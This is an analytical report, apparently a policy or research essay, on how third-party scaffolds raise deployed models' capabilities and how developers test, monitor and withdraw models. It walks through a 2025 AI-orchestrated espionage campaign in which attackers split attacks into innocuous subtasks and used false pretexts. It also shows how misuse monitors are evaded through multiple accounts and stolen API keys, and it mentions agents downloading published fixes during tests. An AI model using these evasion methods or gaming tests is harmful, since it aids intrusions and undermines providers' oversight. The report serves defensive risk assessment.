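These estimates are weaker evidence about scaffolds than they first appear. The survey also covers prompting, ways of choosing among answers, and further training on tools or better data. Its scaffolding category has three entries, and Davidson and colleagues had enough data to give a number for only one, LATS. They relied on published results and ran no experiments, and the researchers who reported those results may have picked tests that made their methods look good. Some of the larger models used for comparison also had too little training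 for their size, which made extra compute look less useful and the added technique look more useful.

The unit can also give absurdly high values. On HotpotQA, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent, while going from GPT‑3.5 to GPT‑4, a roughly tenfold increase in compute, added 15 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, LATS was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. But this estimate uses only two data points to fit the line, and a large factor may mean only that more training barely helps on that test. For tasks that a bare model cannot attempt, such as operating laboratory equipment, the ratio has no meaning. Davidson and colleagues recommended comparing one agent design with another instead.

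The gain may also change over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal Anthropic estimate that techniques of this kind make AI about three times as efficient each year. That estimate includes improved training data, which goes into new models, so it does not measure how quickly outsiders improve a released model.

### The same accuracy for a hundredth of the cost

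In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared agent designs using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of agent tests. HAL typically runs each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that test. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so changing the scaffold could be worth as much as two years of progress.

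Cutting the cost of each attempt can raise the overall chance of success if someone can recognise a good attempt. Suppose an attempted break-in costs $100 and succeeds 1% of the time. If a better scaffold cuts the cost to $1 without changing the success rate, $100 pays for 100 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A developer that tested only a few attempts, or assumed that nobody would pay for more, would be surprised even though the model was no better at any single attempt.

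Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether models or scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy. They converted each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which counts a rise from 94% to 95% about five times as heavily as one from 50% to 51%. A regression on the logarithm of cost and on which test the agent took explained about 52% of the variation, adjusted for the number of variables. Adding a variable for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding one for each model.

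This result does not mean that scaffolds matter more than models in general. Stronger models tend to cost more, so the cost variable accounts for part of their advantage. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one test, which let the regression fit their effects to that test, whereas each model got a single average effect across several. The result also depends on what HAL included, since a few poor scaffolds and a group of similarly strong models would make scaffolds look decisive.

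The size of the measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues measured most effects relative to HAL's general scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code. They point out that many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline with no tools. Some specialised scaffolds may also be too closely tailored to their own test to work well elsewhere.

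On a test of scientific programming, a scaffold that had models debug their own code consistently made them more accurate and cheaper to run. But on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, switching to a specialised research scaffold improved some models and made others worse. The gap a developer found on its last model is therefore an unreliable guide to the gap on its next one.

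### When the model cannot keep its reasoning

One of the largest recent differences was between two scaffolds run by the same tester. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results on a set of simple games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

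| Reasoning setting | Score, standard scaffold | Score, OpenAI's context features | Cost, standard scaffold (nearest $1,000) | Cost, OpenAI's context features (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
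| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores in the two scaffolds, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gain ranged from 36 points at maximum to more than 80 at low. In the standard scaffold, if the model works out after thirty moves that a switch opens a distant door but leaves this out of its notes, it may have to rediscover it. Such lost work would explain why the reasoning setting mattered greatly in the standard scaffold and hardly at all in the other. On games that Astra solved in both, the context features also cut token use by 49%.

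The gain came from features that OpenAI had before release and could use in its own tests, so it isn't evidence that community builders can add 37 points to what a developer already knows its model can do. Outside testers are more likely to underestimate a model, because they may choose a minimal scaffold to compare different companies' models fairly. For that reason, ARC Prize now reports both a score measured under equal conditions and a score measured with the features the developer designed for its model.

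ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside scaffold that let it execute code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, the model wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict the patrols' movements, plus one that compared its predictions with what happened. In effect, it built part of its own scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues mention that future models may need less outside help because they could build their own scaffolds, but they expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so.

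### Swapping one working scaffold for another

Differences are usually much smaller when both scaffolds already let the model run code and see the results. In February 2026 METR tested whether commercial coding products did better than the simple scaffolds it uses to measure time horizons. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT‑5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step, uses other model calls to rate them, and carries out the one rated highest.

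To allow for chance, METR used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results and recalculates the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, almost exactly what one would expect from two equally good scaffolds. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

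Products made for conversation may have no advantage when they run without a user. GPT‑5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR did not test GPT‑5‑Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better, but its researcher doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a considerable surprise, and would equal about seven months of progress at the average rate METR found for 2019 to 2025.

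In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Vats and Golev likewise found small differences in success. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also tended to fail in the same ways with both models.

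An 8-point gap in a single run may not be due to the scaffold. Liu and Han (2026) checked for this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that provides only a command line. On 45 hard software repairs, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while changing the model altered 26%. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks, mini-SWE-agent 37 and OpenCode 38.

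On a larger set of 445 scored tasks, eight of twelve single-model comparisons ruled out differences of more than 5 points. But OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other scaffolds with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a long reply was cut off. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode did 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent. A developer that tried only one scaffold could therefore miss a moderate gain with its model, even if scaffolds are equally good on average.

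Costs varied more than success did, though not always. The most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10% more with Opus 5.5. Costs differed partly because Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with another model, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took many more steps and each added to the history.

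Other coding tests had similar results. *SWE-Serve* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, with the companies' own products on 53 tasks. GPT‑5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in Codex and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested one fixed model with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding scaffold. According to Liu and Han's summary, the updates brought no significant improvement and nearly doubled token use.

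*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a larger spread, 27.4 points across five scaffolds with the same model. Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. Some of the spread may therefore come from how well the researchers connected each scaffold to the test. A poor connection is still an elicitation failure, but a developer can find it by reading its own logs.

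Once a developer has properly tested a model in a complete scaffold, another popular coding scaffold should usually change its success rate on familiar programming tasks by only a few points. This evidence doesn't extend to scaffolds that connect the model to something the developer's tests lacked, because none of these comparisons added anything like XBOW's specialist tools or validators.

### What the baseline lacked

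Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, added the parts of a scaffold one at a time to see which mattered. Their main test used past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build machine-learning models. In the simplest arrangement, the language model wrote a complete program as text and received an error message if it failed. The largest effect they measured came from the next step, which let the model work in a session where it could inspect files, run commands and debug.

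Further additions helped little or not at all. The researchers compared four strategies for choosing which earlier solution to build on and found no significant difference between them. They then let a single session run for 24 hours, with the model deciding what to try next. On a smaller set of contests, this session earned a medal in 55.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% for three agents that worked in parallel and exchanged messages. The three agents did worse partly because they were worse at picking their best submission.

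Brilliantov and colleagues also compared the plain session with four published scaffolds for machine-learning work. With the open model GLM 5.2, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of contests, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. It sent its growing history to the model again at every step, which made its model calls more expensive. They cost about $12 per run, six times as much as those of one of the published scaffolds, although hardware was the larger expense for both.

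Many of the large gains elsewhere would be explained if the baseline lacked a basic ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for the smaller GPT‑5.4‑mini on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Many of these scaffolds lifted it above the larger GPT‑5.4, which had no scaffold. In Meta's security test, GPT‑4 Turbo could not test its answers on the program, and in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, Astra could not keep its unwritten reasoning. Once a scaffold supplies such an ability, a second way of supplying it adds little.

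Tests can also lack information that an attacker could find online. When Liu and Han first gave agents access to the web, the agent downloaded the published fix for the bug it was supposed to repair in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the internet, which was right for a test of programming skill. An attacker looking for an existing exploit would have no reason to do either. A developer's offline test may therefore measure a model's own skill correctly but understate what someone could do with the model and a search tool.

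### Do stronger models gain less?

Whether stronger models still need scaffolds depends partly on the task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode, using ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. It was 0.6 points with the strongest DeepSeek model and larger with some weaker ones.

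On ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a whole program from scratch, the same two leading models gained 8.8 and 7.3 points from OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that repairs usually affect only a few files and follow a familiar procedure, whereas building an entire program leaves the model much more to organise. Weaker models did not benefit consistently, possibly because they could not use the extra structure.

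The researchers built their own scaffold to see where the gains came from. When recreating jq, a tool for processing data, an agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved, but passed only 25% of the tests. In the researchers' scaffold, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. With a calendar program, the agent had run the original too few times, only three before starting to write. In the new scaffold, it ran the program 45 times and did better. Subagents with jobs specific to this kind of task helped most, while general-purpose subagents and compressing the history made results worse.

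The decline in gains on repairs is less certain than the contrast between tasks. The decline with Qwen is only about 3 points, and Liu and Han cite research in which ten identical runs on a related repair test differed by up to 6 points. The choice of baseline can also easily create a trend. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested small models in five scaffolds, one of which failed at every size. If the worst scaffold always scores near zero, the gap between best and worst grows whenever the model improves, even if the working scaffolds stay equally far apart. In that study, the apparent growth in the gap almost disappeared when the researchers left out the failing scaffold.

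*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a prediction, made before the data were collected, that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Five models answered GAIA questions in three scaffolds: ReAct, one in which the model wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one that divided planning, acting and reviewing among three roles. On the easier questions, Anthropic's models fitted the prediction. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku (the smallest model), 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

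On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus 4.7 gained the most, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% with the three roles. GPT‑5.5's gap was only 6 points. Strong models therefore needed little help with easy work, but at least one benefited greatly when the work was hard.

The scaffold's structure probably doesn't explain all of Opus's 28-point gap. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds, which improved Opus's results by similar amounts, had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also had to exclude attempts that failed because of a fault in the provider's software, and counting them as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, so a scaffold that added planning may have replaced something customers could have had by turning reasoning on.

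### Training can replace a scaffold or tie a model to one

Brilliantov and colleagues argue that training models for agent work now does much of what elaborate scaffolds once did. In the machine-learning contests, the strong models searched for solutions without a program controlling when they refined or abandoned an idea. Gemma 4, a smaller model, did better on average in one of the elaborate scaffolds, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers did not compare versions of the same model trained with and without agent tasks, so their explanation is an inference from models that also differ in other ways.

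If they are right, outsiders should be less able to surprise a developer in areas where it has trained its model heavily. Software repair is the clearest case, because companies have worked on it for years and can check results automatically. Developers may have paid much less attention to unusual industrial systems or long fraud schemes, so a model may still need a scaffold for procedures it has not learned.

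Training inside one scaffold can also make a model worse in others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when run in another. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may improve Claude and Claude Code together in a way outsiders can't easily copy. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents train other models, offers some support for this. The companies' own scaffolds outperformed OpenCode in every comparison but one, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% in Claude Code and 17.3% in OpenCode. But the SWE-Serve results conflict with this pattern, so a developer cannot assume its own product is the best scaffold for its model.

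### How wide a margin to leave

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers keep a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before tests show a dangerous level of ability. They cite a rule Anthropic published in 2023, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

Such a rule already accounts for scaffolds that only make a model succeed more often. Suppose a test has 100 dangerous tasks, and a model succeeds at least 10% of the time on 30 of them and never on the rest. If a new scaffold raises its success rate on those 30 tasks to 90%, the model becomes much more useful to an attacker, but under the rule the developer has already counted all 30 and can judge the risk as though the model did them reliably.

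If another scaffold adds a missing tool that makes 25 of the other tasks possible, the total rises from 30 to 55 and the model passes the threshold. Lowering the required success rate from 10% to 1% would not have revealed this, because the model had never succeeded at any of those 25. The question about the producer of *Blow Out* in Kim and colleagues' experiments was a small example of such a jump. To detect a jump in advance, a developer has to give the model the missing tool or information during testing, or set a lower threshold for the number of tasks. The developer cannot work out how much lower to set it from the results of one general coding scaffold.

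## Speed, visibility and withdrawal once access is public

A developer that cannot foresee every useful tool may still learn of one in time to act. That depends on how quickly outsiders get results, how much of their work the developer can see, and whether it can still withdraw the model.

### From hours to more than a year

The delay between a model's release and a notable outside result has varied enormously.

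| Scaffold and model | Model released | Outside result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | First runs the same day, verified score in December | Hours, then weeks |
| XBOW with GPT‑5 | August 2025 | August 2025 | 8 days |
| AutoGPT with GPT‑4 | 14 March 2023 | Repository on 16 March, release on 30 March | 2 to 16 days |
| ARTEMIS with GPT‑5 | August 2025 | December 2025 | 4 months |
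| SWE-agent with GPT‑4 Turbo | November 2023 | April 2024 | 5 months |
| SWE-agent, counted from the first GPT‑4 | March 2023 | April 2024 | Just over a year |

A thirteen-day stage like the GPT‑5.6 preview would have been long enough to include XBOW's result and Poetiq's first runs, if both companies had been among the early users. It would have ended three days before AutoGPT's release and months before the results from ARTEMIS and SWE-agent. A nine-month stage, the length of GPT‑2's staged release, would have covered everything except the last row.

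Poetiq and XBOW were fast because they already had a working scaffold and only had to connect a new model to it. AutoGPT was new but simple enough to build quickly. SWE-agent took longer because its designers had to test how well GPT‑4 Turbo worked with different commands and file displays. No single stage length suits both quick builds and scaffolds that need this kind of experimentation.

The delays are also biased in two ways. Researchers finish their experiments some time before they publish, so the true delay for ARTEMIS was shorter than four months. On the other hand, the table can include a delay only after somebody succeeds and announces it. Better scaffolds for GPT‑5 may still come, and a criminal who built one would have no reason to announce it.

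### Eighteen releases a week

Builders keep changing a scaffold after its first success. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* counts the releases of five open-source coding scaffolds between March 2025 and February 2026. Three of them (Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code) come from companies that also make models. The two community scaffolds, OpenCode and OpenHands, had the highest and lowest release rates, averaging 18 and 1.5 releases a week respectively. Microsoft's code editor VS Code averaged 0.8. At its average rate, OpenCode would release about 33 versions during a thirteen-day preview.

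Many of these releases are minor. Only about 43 of Qwen Code's 288 releases were stable versions, though that is still more than one a week. The rest were pre-release builds or nightly snapshots. Updates also don't reliably improve results, as the researchers found when they ran 35 versions of Qwen Code with the same model.

Individual releases did make a difference, though. Those with more new features tended to solve more of the 50 test tasks (the correlation was 0.44), while changes to context management or to the connection with the model most often coincided with worse results. Some updates also install automatically. A developer therefore can't assume that every release is an improvement, or that test results from last month's version still apply to the one its customers are running.

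### OpenClaw

Some scaffolds attract little attention for months and then suddenly gain a huge number of users. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. The program runs on the user's computer, gives a model tools and a lasting memory, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

*Star History Monthly Feb 2026* (Adela, 2026) reports that OpenClaw gained more than 199,000 GitHub stars in ten weeks and drew two million website visitors in one week. It had 247,000 stars by 2 March, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), and at its peak it reached 100,000 in under 48 hours. AutoGPT received 44,000 stars in its first seven days.

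Stars measure interest more than use, but by early April an estimated 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running. They used Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models that were already public. No developer had to approve a new release stage before large numbers of people connected an autonomous agent to their calendars and messages, so developers had no planned point at which to reconsider.

### What a hosted provider can see

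Most public users never report to the developer, so it learns about their scaffolds mainly from traffic. If a customer's scaffold tests a company's network for weaknesses, the developer sees the account's key, the full text of each prompt, including the list of tools, and the model's replies. A tool list with a network scanner and a password cracker already distinguishes this customer from someone repairing a login page. Over several days, the developer can also see how fast the requests arrive and whether other accounts send nearly identical instructions.

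Because the scaffold runs outside the provider's systems, the provider doesn't know whether it carried out a command, what it left out of the results, or what other software did between requests. Calls to another company's model do not appear in the provider's logs. The provider also can't confirm from the traffic that the network's owner agreed to the test.

An attacker can also divide a job among several accounts. Suppose an automatic monitor flags 5% of an attacker's requests and 1% of an honest security tester's, each independently, and the provider investigates any account with at least five flags. If the attacker sends 200 requests from one account, the chance of an investigation is about 97%, compared with 5% for an honest tester who sends the same number. If the attacker spreads the 200 requests evenly over ten accounts, the chance that any of them is investigated is less than 3%.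 To detect this reliably, the provider would have to link the accounts, which it cannot do for those held with a competitor.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built its own framework around Claude Code and connected it mostly to ordinary open-source security tools. The framework hid the campaign's purpose by dividing each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws or checking a password, and giving them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed in their prompts to be employees of security firms doing defensive tests.

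Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than a person could work. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of this sustained activity, and spent the next ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying the organisations affected.

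By then the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. In one case it had the agents search a technology company's databases and sort the stolen information by its intelligence value. The group also appears to have passed lasting access to other teams, and Anthropic could not revoke that access by closing Claude accounts. The report gives no date for the first intrusion, so the delay before detection is unknown.

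Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. A better scaffold could do part of that checking, as XBOW's validators do in authorised tests.

The detection came too late for the organisations already breached, but Anthropic could use the case to improve its monitoring. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later compared the group with other malicious users. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 0 to 100 on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact.

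The espionage group scored 100. It had used only 30 distinct attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts had used more. The scaffold that chained the techniques together set the group apart. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked it much too low. But the scores reflect Anthropic's own judgement, and the sample includes only accounts that the company caught and knew enough about to classify.

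### After the warning

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the method, from state services to lone individuals. By then anyone could download frameworks such as PentAGI that reproduce much of the same scaffolding. Ten months of public warning had helped Anthropic look for such attacks but had not stopped the technique from spreading widely.

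Some attackers also hid their activity in legitimate customers' accounts. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, using a program that rotated among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An account's history is much less useful to a provider when an attacker and the owner are both using the account.

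The same investigations offer some support for restricting the strongest models. They found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of illicit distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. The findings cover only what Anthropic detected.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on sources of evidence about such attacks, predicts that API logs will become less informative. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no record with its developer. They will have more reason to do so as open-weight models improve, or if safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive for their purposes. Stricter safeguards can therefore reduce misuse of a hosted model but leave its developer unable to observe the most determined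 users.

### Switching off Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, after a report that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company therefore suspended Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for everyone.

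*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records how quickly one user lost access to a hosted model used around the world. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison, a programmer, ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, and the calls began to fail at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

The suspension also cut off American customers, although the order concerned foreign nationals. The public model stayed offline for nearly three weeks, until Anthropic restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls. A set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back under an approval dated 26 June. Anthropic already knew who those organisations were, and it is much easier to restore access selectively to known users than to an anonymous public.

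Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had also found that several weaker models, which remained available during the suspension, could produce the results in the report. If so, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, even though it harmed customers considerably.

The disruption caused by withdrawing access affects how a developer would respond to a warning about a scaffold. In June a government made the decision, but a company acting on its own would have to interrupt every customer's work, often on incomplete evidence, because of what a few of them might have built. Closing individual accounts is much less disruptive, but the company can do this only if it can tell which accounts are using the dangerous scaffold.

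### Limits on outside scaffolds

In January 2026 Anthropic also blocked community-built scaffolds that posed as Claude Code to run on its subscriptions. These plans charge a flat monthly fee and can be much cheaper than the API for heavy users. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reported that Anthropic's abuse filters banned some accounts by mistake.

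According to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026), an Anthropic employee explained that the disguised tools produced unusual traffic and lacked the telemetry (automatic usage data) that helps the company diagnose faults. The same data could also help a developer notice unusual behaviour. A developer generally has more information about a scaffold it built than about one it sees only through an API.

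On 4 April Anthropic stopped Pro and Max subscribers from using their normal allowance with OpenClaw, citing capacity. The Next Web reported that one copy running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices, whereas a Max subscription cost $200 a month. In May Anthropic proposed letting outside tools back in under a separate monthly credit, which drew angry replies from customers, Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June. According to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), third-party apps continued to draw on subscription limits for the time being.

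None of these rules made the scaffolds less capable, and anyone with an API key could keep using them at full price. Some users said their costs had risen 10- to 50-fold. A well-funded attacker could afford that more easily than a hobbyist, so such rules may discourage harmless experiments more than serious misuse. Those experiments are one way for a developer to learn early what its model can do.

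Users can also move their experiments to another provider. Soon after the January block, OpenCode released a version that worked directly with ChatGPT subscriptions. Traffic that moved to those subscriptions went into OpenAI's logs instead of Anthropic's.

### The same scaffold with another model

OpenCode could switch because, like many scaffolds, it works with models from several companies. Changing the model may require little more than entering a new name and key in the settings. The error message Willison received when Fable 5 went offline included a recommendation to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

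The effect of a withdrawal therefore depends on the best model that remains available. Ziegler reported in April 2026, for example, that on a test made from real flaws in open-source applications, XBOW's scaffold missed 40% of the flaws with GPT‑5, 18% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% with GPT‑5.5. If OpenAI had then withdrawn GPT‑5.5, XBOW could have gone back to Opus 4.6 and missed 18% of the flaws instead of 10%. To stop the scaffold from working, several competing companies would have had to withdraw their models at once.

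The loss would be greater for a scaffold that had to switch to a model with downloadable weights. Imbue's loop for ARC puzzles scored little more than a third as much with the open-weight Kimi K2.5 as with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Prompts and tools designed around one model may also work poorly with another. But a builder who has downloaded the weights can keep improving the scaffold indefinitely.

### A public model and a restricted one

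Portability also weakens a developer's control over a model it has never released to the public, if a competitor sells a similar one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Sixteen days later, Ziegler presented GPT‑5.5 as offering "Mythos-like hacking" to everyone. In XBOW's test, GPT‑5.5 performed better without an application's source code than GPT‑5 had with it, and with the source code it found nearly everything.

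But Ziegler had no measurements of Mythos and based the comparison on what others had said about it. The test used flaws that people had already discovered, so some of them might have been in newer models' training data. XBOW also had a commercial interest in the claim.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two models directly. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT‑5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. On the institute's expert-level tasks, which test narrower skills, GPT‑5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

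Anthropic then supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the newer version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT‑5.5. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulation, involving an industrial control system, that no model had solved before. Ten attempts are too few to measure such differences well, because two equally good models would still show a gap as large as 6 to 3 by chance more than a third of the time.

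Tests closer to what Anthropic had claimed for Mythos found a wider gap between it and GPT‑5.5. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security specialist with a penetration testing background, cites ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos reached the most serious level on 16 to 18 of 41 bugs, and GPT‑5.5 on only 1 or 2. XBOW's later test also found Mythos substantially better than GPT‑5.5 at finding flaws by reading code. But GPT‑5.5 was much cheaper, and XBOW considered it probably the better choice for most purposes.

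By late April, the public could buy a model that did roughly as well as Mythos Preview at breaking into simulated networks but was much worse at building advanced attacks. Restricting Mythos still withheld an important ability, although a rival company's customers could already do part of what the restriction was meant to delay.

### Looking for Mythos's bugs with small models

Other researchers tried even cheaper models on the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Fort did so in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within two days of the announcement. Fort's company, AISLE, sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws. Fort gave eight models, mostly small or open-weight, the faulty code for two of Mythos's discoveries, in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only one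 of the eight fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

Fort concluded that the system around a model mattered more than the model. The experiment could not establish that, because Fort had already done the hardest part of the search by selecting the code. The OpenBSD prompt also directed the models to the relevant operation. Most of the models that Fort later tested on the repaired FreeBSD code still reported a flaw at least some of the time, and a tool that did this would overwhelm its user with false alarms.

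*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that the security company Semgrep tested models with most of the help removed. Semgrep ran models including Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.4 in Claude Code, pointed them to the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None correctly identified either of the two flaws. Most attempts failed even when Semgrep named the exact function.

AISLE responded with *System Over Model*, which introduced nano-analyzer, a free scaffold that examines code file by file. It prompts a model to describe where untrusted data enters a file, then to suggest possible flaws, and then has the candidates checked over several rounds. AISLE reported that small models in this scaffold repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, but it did not report finding the OpenBSD one.

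In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar tested nano-analyzer on a larger scale, running it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT‑OSS‑20B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Both runs seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma had hallucinated a safety check, while GPT‑OSS had found the flaw but rated it uncertain in two of three rounds.

When clearbluejar repeated the steps that had failed, Gemma found the flaw in 17 of 17 scans of the file, and the GPT‑OSS finding passed the checking stage in 11 of 14 repeats. A tester who stopped after one run would have concluded that the models could not identify the flaw.

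False alarms were the greater obstacle. The first Gemma run had approved 30 findings, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw clearbluejar was looking for. The researcher then added a stage that had the same model trace each finding back to a point an attacker could reach, which cut the list from 30 to 5. When clearbluejar gave the new stage the FreeBSD flaw separately, the stage kept it in all five trials.

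This is better evidence for the scaffold than Fort's first experiment, because the program had to search a whole group of files. But clearbluejar knew which group contained the flaw, and neither researcher used the small models to build a working attack, something Mythos had done without human help. The whole project cost about $12 in rented computing. Both models can also run on a single home graphics card, where neither OpenAI nor Google could see the work or stop it.

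## Re-testing, bounties and staging by tool

A developer can also keep testing a model for danger after release, as outsiders' scaffolds improve. GPT‑4 stayed in OpenAI's API for more than three and a half years, during which its launch tests became a steadily poorer guide to what people could do with it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published rules on when they reassess a model, but these mostly call for a new assessment when the model changes or a set amount of time has passed.

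### When companies test again

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before Google first releases a frontier model outside the company. Google checks later versions after each round of post-training, the training that follows the main run. If a version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk, Google does another full assessment.

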